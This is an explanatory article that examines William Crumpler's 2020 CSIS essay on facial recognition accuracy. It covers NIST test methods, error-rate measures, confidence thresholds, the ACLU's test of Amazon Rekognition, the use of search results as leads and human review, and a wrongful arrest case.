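# William Crumpler's 2020 CSIS analysis of facial recognition accuracy

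## The essay and the tests it relied on

Facial recognition software compares faces in photographs or video to check or discover who a person is. Researchers began work on it in the 1960s with methods that could recognize up to ten faces, and by the 2010s companies had built it into smartphones, photo tagging and retail analytics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). Police use it to try to identify unknown suspects, and border agencies use it to check travelers' identities. Much of the public evidence on how often these systems err comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the US Department of Commerce that has tested the software for more than two decades.

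In spring 2020 William Crumpler wrote a short essay to explain those test results to policymakers. *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?* appeared on the Technology Policy Blog of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a private research institution in Washington. The essay's leading figure is "as of April 2020", and it draws on a NIST report of March 27 that year. Crumpler was then a research assistant in the center's Technology Policy Program. He had trained in materials science and engineering and later became a research associate, according to iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism project that republished the essay in October 2020. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the essay's views are Crumpler's alone. After publication, he replaced one statistic on the pace of improvement with another that he thought more indicative.

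Crumpler argues that facial recognition has improved very fast and that the best algorithms are nearly perfect with clear, posed photos. They do much worse in real settings, and vendors differ widely. An operator can reduce false matches by requiring a higher score before the system reports a match, but the system will then miss more of the right people. Crumpler thinks criticism based solely on false matches misstates the risk when investigators use the software only to generate leads and people check every result. As accuracy rises, he expects the danger to come increasingly from systems that work, because governments and companies could use them to track people through public space. He therefore wants lawmakers to write rules for where the technology is going. He draws the same conclusion in a companion essay, *The Problem of Bias in Facial Recognition*.

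### The debate of 2019 and early 2020

Lawmakers were already acting when the essay came out. San Francisco became the first US city to ban facial recognition in May 2019, and that October California blocked police from using it in body cameras. Finklea, Harris and colleagues describe both measures in *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a report for Congress. No federal law specifically governed police use. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform held a hearing on government use in June 2019, where the chair described the concerns as bipartisan and hoped for "commonsense, concrete proposals", according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. The committee turned to commercial systems in January 2020. The committee's record of that hearing, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), includes an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) report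 on a test in which Amazon's software falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, which Crumpler's essay also discusses. In February, the House Homeland Security Committee questioned the Department of Homeland Security's use of the technology at a hearing recorded in *About Face* (2020).

### How a face comparison works

Most systems work in three steps. They first detect whether an image contains a face. They then extract features from that face and turn them into a template, a mathematical representation. Finally, they compare the template with one or more stored templates and produce a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces are. A template is usually about two kilobytes and takes between a tenth of a second and a second to make, according to *Facial Recognition Performance and Its Measurement* (Grother, 2020), a talk by one of the NIST scientists who run the tests.

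Crumpler mentions the distance between features and the texture of the skin as examples of what a system compares. These examples help a reader picture the process, but nobody outside the developer could read such measurements from a modern template. A deep neural network produces the template, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes its contents as "entirely proprietary opaque binary data". Grother also warns against imagining an engine that looks at a face and comes up with a name. A system can match a new photo only to people whose photos someone has already enrolled.

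Different algorithms report similarity scores on different scales. Grother reports a search in which the probe showed an identical twin and the gallery of 1.6 million faces included the sibling. Microsoft's algorithm gave the sibling a score of 0.78, while the algorithm from the French company Idemia gave 3,066. With either algorithm, about 7 in 10,000 searches for people outside the gallery would produce a score that high. Finklea and colleagues point out that the score does not express a degree of certainty, although vendors and users often call it a "confidence score", as Crumpler does. On a scale from zero to one, a score of one means that the system gives two images its highest similarity rating, but they may still show different people.

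Systems use these comparisons for verification and identification. Verification, or one-to-one (1:1) matching, compares a face with one stored photo to confirm a claimed identity. Crumpler's examples are unlocking a smartphone, signing in to a banking app and boarding a plane. Identification, or one-to-many (1:N) matching, compares a photo of an unknown person (the probe) with a database of many known faces (the gallery). His examples are identifying suspects from surveillance footage and finding missing persons or kidnapping victims.

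When a traveler boards a plane under the US system, Customs and Border Protection compares a live photo of the traveler with a gallery that it assembles from the flight's manifest. Grother and the Congressional Research Service class this as one-to-many, while Crumpler and Finklea and colleagues treat it as verification. An automated passport gate is a clearer example of verification because it compares the traveler's face with the photo on the passport's chip and needs no central database.

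Crumpler attributes the better results of verification mainly to cooperation. People who unlock a phone know about the camera and can face it, whereas a fixed camera in a public space captures people however they happen to be positioned. NIST traces poor photos either to the equipment, such as bad lighting or a cheap camera, or to the subject, who may turn away, pull a face or have part of it covered. An attendant who notices a turned head can retake the picture, but nobody does that for a passer-by. Photos used for identification can also come from cooperative subjects. A person who poses for a mugshot is cooperating with the camera even if police then run a one-to-many search with the photo, and NIST's best identification results come from photos of that kind.

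### How NIST runs its tests

NIST began its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) in 2000. Participation is voluntary, free and open to developers anywhere. A developer compiles its algorithm into a software library that fits an interface NIST specifies. NIST runs the library on its own computers without seeing how it works. NIST does not train the software, and the software may not adapt to the photos during the test. The photos stay at NIST, so developers cannot practice on them. NIST publishes the error rates beside the developers' names.

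The 2019 report, one of several that Crumpler cites, covers identification. It gives results for 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. NIST called it the largest public and independent evaluation of face recognition ever conducted. The evaluation used four sets of photos.

| Photo set | Number of photos | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 26.6 million, of 12.3 million people | Reasonably well-controlled portraits from US law enforcement, 2002 to 2017 |
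| Webcam photos | 3.2 million | Small, low-contrast detention photos, often at an angle |
| Profile photos | 200,000 | Side views from the same sessions as the mugshots |
| Wild photos | 2.5 million | Press and amateur photos from the internet |

NIST searched the webcam and profile photos against a gallery of mugshots, but it searched wild photos against other wild photos. Both pictures in a wild search may therefore be poor, which makes the test harder than the usual police search, where a bad probe photo is compared with decent mugshots. The wild set is also less secret than the others because its photos were already on the internet, although developers did not know which ones NIST had chosen.

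The sealed design makes the results hard to game, and the algorithms can be compared because NIST tests them all on the same photos. It also limits what a buyer can learn, because the algorithms are prototypes from research laboratories, and Grother cautions that tracing a product on sale back to a version that NIST tested "is not easy". The 2019 report leaves out video, which NIST had tested separately, and the mistakes people make when they review the results, so a vendor's score in an FRVT report covers only one component of a police department's search process.

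After Crumpler wrote, NIST split FRVT into two programs, in August 2023 according to AFCEA, a defense communications association. According to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) took over the one-to-one and one-to-many tests. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) took tasks such as estimating age and judging image quality. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the split was made to clarify scope, and the procedures for taking part stayed the same. NIST put the program on hold in August 2025 to upgrade its systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test.

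### What the error rates measure

A system can fail to match a person it should match, or it can match the wrong person. NIST counts these errors separately, and counts them differently for verification and identification. The examples below come from NIST and Grother, except the threshold of 1.5 in the last row, which is an illustration.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, verification (FNMR) | Share of comparisons of the same person that score too low to match | At 0.6%, Idemia's level in 2020, 6 of every 1,000 rightful users fail |
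| Miss rate, identification (FNIR) | Share of searches that fail to return a person who is in the gallery | 58 failures in 154,549 searches make 0.038% |
| False positive rate, verification (FMR) | Share of comparisons of two different people that the system accepts | At one in a million, Apple's claim for Face ID, a million comparisons with strangers yield about one false match |
| False positive rate, identification (FPIR) | Share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return a match | 828 false alarms in 331,254 searches make 0.25% |
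| Rank-one miss rate | Share of searches in which the right person is in the gallery but is not the top result, with no threshold | At 0.31%, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC fails in 31 of 10,000 searches |
| Threshold | Similarity score below which the system reports no match | With a threshold of 1.5, a search that scores Alice 1.92 and Bob 1.34 returns only Alice |

The false positive rates for the two tasks can't be compared directly because they are on very different scales. The 828 false alarms in the table came from searching for 331,254 probes in a gallery of 26.1 million photos, which is an error in 0.25% of searches. If the software compares each probe with every photo, it makes about 8.6 trillion comparisons, and the error rate per comparison is roughly one in 10 billion. As long as errors are rare, the false positive rate of a search is about the rate for a single comparison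 multiplied by the number of photos in the gallery. A rate of one in a million per comparison is strict enough for a phone, but in a search of 26.1 million photos it would produce about 26 false matches for every probe. NIST notes that this arithmetic holds strictly only for algorithms that carry out a search as a series of one-to-one comparisons, and some algorithms work differently.

The rank-one miss rate does not count false positives. With no threshold, the system always returns a candidate, even when the person in the probe photo is not in the gallery, so its false positive rate is 100%. Investigators can tolerate this because they examine the candidates themselves, but an automatic alarm with no threshold would be useless.

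A claim that a system is "98% accurate" has no definite meaning on its own. Grother built a gallery of 104 million border-crossing photos of 32.6 million people and searched it with 2.3 million visa photos of people in it. In 2% of searches, the top result from a 2019 algorithm by the US company now called ROC was not the right person. With a threshold that allowed a false alarm in one of every 100 searches for people not in the gallery, the miss rate was 8.3%. It rose to 41% when Grother required each search to return every photo of the person above the threshold. A salesperson could therefore describe the same software, tested on the same photos, as 98%, 92% or 59% accurate. The choice of measure also changes how vendors compare. NEC's algorithm missed 0.4% when judged by the top result and 0.6% with the threshold, so ROC's miss rate was five times NEC's on the first measure and about fourteen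 times on the second.

The photos matter as much. In the 2019 report, one Microsoft algorithm had a rank-one miss rate of 0.3% with mugshots and 3.3% with wild photos. The number of false positives also depends on how many of the people who pass the camera are in the gallery. False positives have few chances to occur at a boarding gate, where nearly everyone is in the gallery. But hardly any visitors to a stadium are on the watchlist it checks them against, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 200 false alarms in a crowd of 20,000.

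A figure needs its test conditions to be usable. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* includes them when it reports that Iris ID's algorithm missed 1.08% of comparisons between border photos at a false match rate of one in a million. Crumpler also gives most of these conditions, but largely in his notes. For instance, the essay's highest accuracy figure, 99.97%, corresponds to the leading verification algorithm's miss rate of 0.03%, which the notes show applies to visa photos and a false match rate of one in 10,000. The note on wild photos labels an identification miss rate with NIST's abbreviation for verification. A legislator who read only the main text would see "accuracy" and "error rate" treated as the same quantity from one paragraph to the next.

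## Accuracy with good photos and in real settings

The accuracy figures in the CSIS essay come from several NIST tests and do not all measure the same thing. Most of the details below come from the essay's notes.

| Figure in the essay | Test | Photos or footage | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from 4.1% (2014) to 0.08% (2020) | Identification | Mugshots, gallery of 1.6 million | Rank-one miss rate of the best algorithm |
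| 99.97% | Verification | Visa photos | Share of rightful users accepted, at a false positive rate of one in 10,000 |
| Rise from 0.1% to 9.3% | Identification | Mugshots (gallery of 1.6 million), then wild photos (1.1 million) | Rank-one miss rate of one NEC algorithm |
| Almost tenfold rise over 18 years | Identification | Older and newer mugshots of the same people | Miss rate with a threshold that allows false alarms in 0.1% of searches |
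| 94.4% | Video | 248 people at a boarding gate, gallery of 480 | Share identified, with one false positive |
| 36% to 87%, and a median of 40% | Video | People in a sports arena, gallery of 480 | Share identified |

### Progress with posed photos

For his main figure, Crumpler compares the best algorithm of 2014, from NEC, with the 2020 leader, from the Chinese company Yitu. Both searched the mugshots that NIST assembled for its 2018 test, and the rank-one miss rate fell by a factor of about 51. Using the same photos is fairer than scoring each algorithm on the photos of its own day, because the 2014 test used easier mugshots. Developers told NIST that the gains came from deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from large sets of example photos and cope better with bad lighting and turned heads. Progress was also broader than Crumpler suggests. He writes that more than 30 algorithms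 had overtaken the best of 2014 by 2018, but NIST counted at least 30 developers whose algorithms had done so, and each developer could enter several.

The two miss rates may not be strictly comparable. Crumpler took the older one from a November 2018 report and the newer one from the March 2020 edition. In the 2019 report, what appears to be the same Yitu algorithm had a miss rate of 0.4%, five times the later figure. NIST does not alter the software it tests, so the photos probably changed. In a later edition, NIST (2021) explained that it had removed faulty images, such as profile views, tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts, and that this lowered the miss rates of all algorithms. A similar correction in the 2019 report cut one NEC miss rate from 0.31% to 0.13%.

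If the cleanup explains the drop, the 2014 figure still includes searches that no algorithm could have got right. This would barely affect Crumpler's point, because subtracting the same 0.3 percentage points from 4.1% leaves 3.8%, still about 47 times the newer rate.

The essay originally said that accuracy had improved by a factor of 27 since 2014. This was NIST's finding for searches with a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of searches for people outside the gallery. According to a note at the end of the essay, the number was accurate, but Crumpler considered the rank-one rates more indicative.

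Both numbers can be right because they measure different failures. A rank-one search fails only if someone else ranks first. With a threshold, a search also fails if the right person ranks first but scores too low, which often happens when a photo is old or poor. Algorithms have become much better at ranking the right person first, but their scores for difficult photos have improved more slowly. NEC's 2018 results show the same pattern. Between June and October, its rank-one miss rate fell from 3.2% to 0.31%, a tenfold improvement. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 0.1% of searches, its best miss rate fell from 20% to 5.8%, an improvement of about three and a half times.

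The rank-one rate suits police searches for leads, while the 27-fold gain is the better guide to cameras that raise alarms automatically. Crumpler's main worry about the future is the tracking of people in public places, so the 27-fold gain, which he removed, was arguably the more useful number for assessing that risk.

The 99.97% for verification needs less correction, although it was measured at a fairly lenient false positive rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate Apple claims for Face ID. Crumpler also calls the result comparable to the best iris scanners, for which he cites 99.43% from a 2018 NIST test. His note gives no false positive rate for the iris figure, so comparing the two percentages doesn't establish which method is better.

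### Poor photos and old photos

Crumpler's example of what happens outside ideal conditions is an NEC algorithm whose miss rate rose from 0.1% with mugshots to 9.3% with wild photos. He describes it as "one leading algorithm", which is true, but NEC was unusually weak on wild photos. The 2019 report compares eight algorithms from different developers, and these are some of its rank-one miss rates:

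| Algorithm | Mugshots | Webcam photos | Wild photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-3 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Microsoft-5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Yitu-4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Idemia-5 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Cognitec-3 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5.1% |

The other seven algorithms in the comparison missed between 3.3% and 5.1% of people in wild photos, four to eleven times their miss rates with mugshots. The essay's 93-fold rise is therefore a poor guide to how a typical leading algorithm performs. The essay also leaves out the test with webcam photos, where the best algorithms missed about 1% of people. That test is closer to a common police search than the wild-photo test is, but an operator took the webcam photos in a detention facility, and a frame from a security camera can be far worse.

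These are results without a threshold. With one, the average miss rate on wild photos rose from 4.7% to 35%.

To test the effect of ageing, NIST enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million newer photos, taken up to 18 years later. Crumpler reports that errors rose "by almost a factor of 10" for many middle-tier algorithms when the photos were taken 14 to 18 years apart rather than up to two years apart. His note gives the exact average as 9.24, and NIST's table for six algorithms confirms it.

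The size of the rise in miss rates depends on the measure, which Crumpler does not mention in the essay's main text. He used a strict threshold here, but not for his leading figure. For the same six algorithms at rank one, without a threshold, the average rise is only about fourfold, and the miss rates after 14 to 18 years are between 1.6% and 5.1%. With the threshold, they are between 20% and 42%. An investigator who reviews candidates would still find most people from an old photo, but an automatic watchlist would miss many.

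The label "middle-tier" is also questionable, since NIST says it used "the more accurate algorithms" for this test. NEC's algorithm, the seventh in the table, did much better than the others. With the threshold applied, its miss rate rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. Agencies can limit the problem by taking new photos on a schedule, as happens with passport renewals.

### Surveillance video

The essay's lowest accuracy figures come from footage of people who were not trying to be recognized. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, tested 36 algorithms from 16 commercial suppliers. The software first had to find faces and follow them from frame to frame, despite motion blur, compression and other people blocking the view. Some people cannot be recognized because they never look toward a camera and it does not capture their faces.

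At the boarding gate, a webcam recorded 248 people while they scanned their documents. The best algorithm, from NEC, identified 94.4% of them in a gallery of 480, missing 14, at a threshold that produced one false positive. When the researchers lowered the threshold to allow ten false positives, the algorithm identified 96.4%. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 99.2% of cases. The 94.4% figure therefore reflects the threshold an automatic gate needs as well as the quality of the video.

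The arena results varied much more with the camera. According to the essay's notes, the 87% and 36% figures both come from the same NEC algorithm, although the main text attributes the range to "leading algorithms". The 87% came from a camera mounted at six feet, and the 36% came from a camera mounted at eight feet at a door. Height alone does not explain the gap, because Grother and colleagues report that NEC's algorithm missed 13% of people queuing at a concession stand with the camera at six feet and 15% with it at eight feet. Something else about the door, such as the angle or the lighting, must account for most of the difference.

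On the six-foot camera, the median algorithm identified 40% of people, while NEC's identified 87%. NEC's closest rivals, four developers that the researchers also counted among the more accurate, identified 57% to 68%. A buyer in 2017 needed both a strong algorithm and a well-placed camera, since even the best algorithm could fail with a badly placed one.

NIST published these video results in March 2017, three years before Crumpler's essay, and developers had submitted the algorithms in December 2015. Crumpler gives the year of the test but does not mention that the software was more than four years old. He presents the video results alongside still-photo results from 2020, so part of the gap between them comes from the age of the software, and the rest from the difficulty of video.

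### Differences between vendors

Crumpler rightly stresses that vendors differ widely, but he overstates by how much. He writes that many providers may have error rates "several orders of magnitude higher than the leaders". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so several of them would normally mean a factor of at least a thousand. His own note gives much smaller ratios for verification with visa photos:

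| Position among the algorithms tested | Miss rate | Rightful users rejected per 10,000 | Multiple of the leader's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (Yitu) | 0.03% | 3 | 1 |
| Median | 0.64% | 64 | 21 |
| Third quartile | 2.1% | 210 | 70 |

The median and third-quartile rates are 10 to 100 times the leader's. A quarter of the algorithms did worse than 2.1%, but an algorithm would have to reject 30% of rightful users to be a thousand times worse than Yitu's. A few may have been that inaccurate, since NIST found miss rates above 50% in some identification tests, but these numbers do not support the claim for "many" providers.

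A 21-fold difference still matters, because an airport or a bank with a million users would have to deal with 6,400 failures instead of 300. The vendor's name is not enough to judge an algorithm's accuracy, since versions from the same company can differ as much. One NEC algorithm in the 2019 report prepared templates much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people.

### Where the results stand in 2026

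With posed photos, the leading algorithms had little room left to improve on Crumpler's figures. In February 2023 Idemia's algorithm achieved 99.88% accuracy, a miss rate of 0.12%, with a gallery of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. NEC had already reached that miss rate at rank one in 2018, once NIST discounted faulty photos, so whether the 2023 result was an advance depends on whether it included a threshold. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest identification results, including every type of mugshot search, though a ranking doesn't show how often an algorithm fails.

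In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) says face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the software uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image quality falls within what he calls a "capture envelope". Within this envelope, the head can be turned or nodded by no more than about five degrees. Even then, he makes exceptions for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic effects. He says the remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries.

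Algorithms often succeed outside those conditions. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten current algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, for a full profile view from 2014 and for photos with shadows or a steeply tilted head. They failed on some of his other photos. One produced only a weak match, only one algorithm found him from another (at rank 15), and none placed him in the top 50 for the hardest. This demonstration used one man's photos and gives no error rate, but it shows that algorithms can now match harder photos than they could in 2020.

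Poor images can also cause false positives, a risk that Crumpler's section on accuracy does not discuss. Grother shows that a tiny image, 32 by 24 pixels, can receive a high similarity score when compared with a photo of someone else. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. So a bad probe photo may lead police to the wrong person as well as cause them to miss the right one.

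The clearest recent evidence on poor imagery comes from a new round of the video test. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 with the best of 31 algorithms submitted in 2024, on seven sets of footage, and published these miss rates for six of them:

| Footage | Gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
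|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The starting points differ from Crumpler's figures because the galleries and thresholds differ. For example, the 200 false positives in the arena occurred in about 133 hours of footage, or three every two hours. The boarding-gate baseline is also uncertain, since the 2017 report gives a miss rate of 18% for a gallery of that size. Even so, the best algorithms had clearly become much more accurate in the arena and at the gate, which Crumpler used to show the technology's weakness. Unposed television footage of celebrities remained hard because both the probe and gallery images were poor. In a separate test, algorithms could recognize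 people at 300 meters, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 meters and beyond.

These results are from conference slides. NIST first planned to publish a report in late 2024 or early 2025, according to its official page for the test, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). The slides gave a later date, the second or third quarter of 2025.

### Whether the tests represent police use

In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Oxford researchers Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that near-perfect test results are a misleading guide to how well the technology works on the street. They say that test photos are too clean, galleries are too small and the people in them do not represent the population that police will scan. They cite an independent review of the London Metropolitan Police's live trials, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

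The London figure is consistent with NIST's results. If few passers-by are on the watchlist, most alerts can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. The public can therefore infer little from a high laboratory score about how often a police alert will be right.

NIST researchers support the complaint about clean photos. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) explain that the lowest error rates come from "mostly excellent" mugshots taken with an attendant present. They add that real databases contain images nobody could match, including rotated photos and clerical mistakes, and that users should add an error rate to NIST's figures to allow for them. But the critics, who mention NIST's mugshots and webcam photos, omit its tests with wild photos and video, which address the same concern.

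The complaint about gallery size is stronger for poor images than for good ones. When NIST increased a mugshot gallery from 640,000 people to 12 million, the rank-one miss rate of the most accurate algorithm rose only from 0.26% to 0.31%. If that trend continued, a gallery of 300 million would raise it to about 0.38%. In the 2017 footage from the luggage area, where low-resolution cameras filmed people from above and to the side, Grother and colleagues found that a tenfold larger gallery nearly doubled the best algorithm's miss rate, from 28% to 53%. A larger gallery also brings more false positives, even with good photos.

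Even with better photos, police searches would differ from NIST's tests, because NIST calculates miss rates only from searches for people who are in the gallery, whereas police often search for someone who is not. The 2017 report suggests that the chance of finding a suspect in a criminal database depends on how many offenders have been arrested before, and cites a US reoffending rate of about 60%. If 60% of suspects were in the gallery, even a perfect algorithm would fail to find the suspect in 40% of searches.

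The case for NIST's tests is that they measure progress well. The 2015 and 2024 video algorithms faced the same kinds of scenes under fixed conditions, so easy photos are unlikely to explain the fall in the arena miss rate from 24% to 3%. Canmetin and colleagues call such benchmarks "invaluable for tracking advances in the field". They object to using the scores to predict how a system will perform in a particular deployment, and NIST's scientists largely agree. The 2017 report advised buyers to run field tests and measure errors on site before relying on a system. An agency benefits from the progress only if it updates its software. Grother gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily.

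## Confidence thresholds and human review

Crumpler also explains how much accuracy depends on the threshold an operator sets. In his example, the average miss rate on wild photos rises from 4.7% with no threshold to 35% with one. He writes that the threshold required an algorithm to be "99% certain of its finding", but that description is wrong. He gives no source for the figures.

### What the threshold required

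The figures match the averages for the eight algorithms that NIST compared in its 2019 report. NIST set the threshold to produce a false positive rate of 1%, so one in 100 searches for people outside the gallery would return a match. That does not mean a reported match has a 99% chance of being right.

The chance that a match is right depends on the share of searches that are for people in the gallery. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with wild photos, 100 for people in the gallery and 900 for people who aren't. With the threshold, the system finds 65 of the 100 and returns false matches in 9 of the other 900 searches, so about 88% of the reported matches are right (65 of 74). With no threshold, the top result is right in about 95 of the 100 searches, but the other 900 all return a wrong candidate, so fewer than 10% of the top results are right.

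The same threshold gives very different results when the mix of searches changes:

| People in the gallery, per 1,000 searches | Right matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 40% |
| 100 | 65 | 9 | 88% |
| 600 | 390 | 4 | 99% |

These calculations leave out the occasional search in which the right person is in the gallery but someone else scores above the threshold. The essay's 99% would happen to be correct if about 60% of searches were for people in the gallery. A camera that checks a crowd against a short watchlist would be closer to the first row.

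Finklea and colleagues warned in October 2020 against reading similarity scores as degrees of certainty. They add that a higher threshold does not make the results more accurate. That claim needs some qualification, because in the example with 100 people in the gallery, the threshold raises the share of correct results from under 10% to 88%, though it also discards about 30 correct ones. Crumpler describes this loss correctly, saying that in about 30% of searches for people in the gallery, the right person came first but scored below the threshold.

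The threshold raises the miss rate more with wild photos than with mugshots or webcam photos. For the same eight algorithms and the same false positive rate, it raised the average miss rate from about 0.6% to 1.8% with mugshots and from 1.9% to 6% with webcam photos. An agency that controls its cameras can therefore use a strict threshold much more easily than a detective with a picture from the street.

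### The ACLU's test of Amazon's system

The best-known dispute over thresholds began in July 2018, when the ACLU of Northern California tested Rekognition, the facial recognition service that Amazon sold to the public and to police. Snow (2018) describes the test in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it with photos of every member of the House and Senate. The test used Amazon's default settings and cost $12.33. The software matched 28 members with photos of other people. Snow called for a moratorium on police use of the technology.

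Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of color was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 other members. Amazon replied that the gallery might explain the difference, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. If the arrest photos disproportionately showed people of color, members of color had more chances of a false match. Snow does not give the makeup of the gallery, so the published results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

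Amazon's main objection concerned the default threshold, a similarity score of 80%. According to a timeline by the ACLU (2018), Amazon said on July 26, the day the ACLU published its results, that it guided police to use at least 95%. The next day it said that even 95% was too low and that police should use 99%. An extract from Amazon's blog post, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), confirms the 99% figure. Crumpler's essay cites only the 95% figure, which was almost two years out of date. The ACLU also found a June 2017 blog post, written by Amazon with a police customer, that used 85%.

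Amazon's 99% confidence threshold is a score on Amazon's own scale. It has no fixed relation to NIST's 1% false positive rate, although a reader of the essay could easily think they are the same setting.

Amazon was right that a higher confidence threshold would produce fewer false matches. But the ACLU's test also used a small gallery, which favored Amazon by giving each search fewer chances to produce a false match. The 28 false matches came from 535 searches of a 25,000-photo gallery, or about one in every 480,000 comparisons. At that rate, a single search of 12 million photos would produce about 25 false matches.

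Amazon's advice also differed from what its customer did. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police user Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo in 2019, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Its system returned the five most similar faces however low their scores, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Deputies did not see the scores, Business Insider reported, citing a Washington Post investigation.

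The sheriff's office replied that it had always treated the results as leads, not matches, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a possible reason for not wanting Amazon's 99% threshold, which would have hidden a correct identification that scored 96.03%. Amazon defended the practice. The head of its artificial intelligence services said that people reviewed every lead, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99% setting were not using the product irresponsibly. The company later published guidelines in which it again told police to use 99% for identification.

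If the ACLU had used the sheriff's settings, the software would have returned five wrong faces for each of the 535 members of Congress, or 2,675 in all. Whether those errors would matter depends on what investigators do with the faces.

### Results used as leads

Crumpler argues that criticism based solely on false matches "misrepresents the risk" because police overwhelmingly use the software to generate leads. Most investigators know that nearly all the candidates it returns are wrong and expect to discard them. He reasons that because people make the final comparison, searches should in theory lead to no more mistaken identifications than police work without the software. He would require a much stricter process where a match serves as evidence or feeds into an automated decision.

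NIST makes a similar distinction. It expects a person to review every investigative search, but to review an automatic watchlist's results only after an alarm. Looking through 50 candidates instead of only the first can cut misses by up to half, but it creates a lot of work. The FBI's mugshot system returns 20 candidates by default, so the 1,000 searches in the earlier example would produce 20,000 candidates, of which at most 100 would be correct matches if the gallery held one photo of each person.

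The essay offers no evidence for "overwhelmingly", and Finklea and colleagues say it is unknown how often police use the technology at each stage of a case. Some uses also fall between a lead and an automated decision. From 2012 to 2020, software at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid flagged customers as shoplifters, and employees confronted them, in one case searching an 11-year-old girl. The software did not act on its own alerts, but the Federation of American Scientists says that the employees who did lacked proper training and that the system relied on poor photos.

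Crumpler's comparison with ordinary police work overlooks how a face search chooses its candidates. Detectives usually suspect someone because of a connection with the crime, whereas a face search picks people who look like the person in the photo, and a larger gallery contains closer lookalikes. If the offender is not in a gallery of 12 million people, the top candidate is the innocent person the algorithm rates as most similar. NIST estimates that its mugshot set includes hundreds of thousands of twins, and says that the twin of a person in a probe photo would typically rank first or second.

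The examiner must then reject a wrong match that looks unusually convincing. The Federation of American Scientists argues that human review is not enough, because algorithms are often more accurate than people and make their mistakes on difficult cases that people may be unable to correct. A poor probe photo makes this worse because it affects both the algorithm and the examiner. NIST notes that reviewers also make errors and need high-resolution images to work accurately.

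People may also defer to the machine. Crumpler concedes that operators could favor a candidate with a high score. Hiding the scores, as the system in Oregon did, removes that temptation, but operators then can't see when a candidate's score is low. POGO's *Key Facts About Face Recognition for Policymaking* argues that overconfidence in a match leads to confirmation bias and careless follow-up. It cites an allegation that New York police sent a witness a single photo from a face search with the text "Is this the guy…?" instead of a proper set of photos. Examples like this show that deference can happen, but not how often.

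Some evidence also supports human review. Finklea and colleagues describe a study by NIST researchers and others in which the best algorithm performed about as well as the best professional face examiners, and people and machines together did better than either alone. In the wrongful arrests that have come to light, however, the person who confirmed the match was often a witness without an examiner's training.

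### Wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after running a facial recognition search on a very poor image from security footage. According to *Questions about Facial Recognition*, a later CSIS paper, the check on the match failed. A contractor identified Williams in a lineup but had seen the crime only in the same footage, so the lineup repeated the comparison the software had already made.

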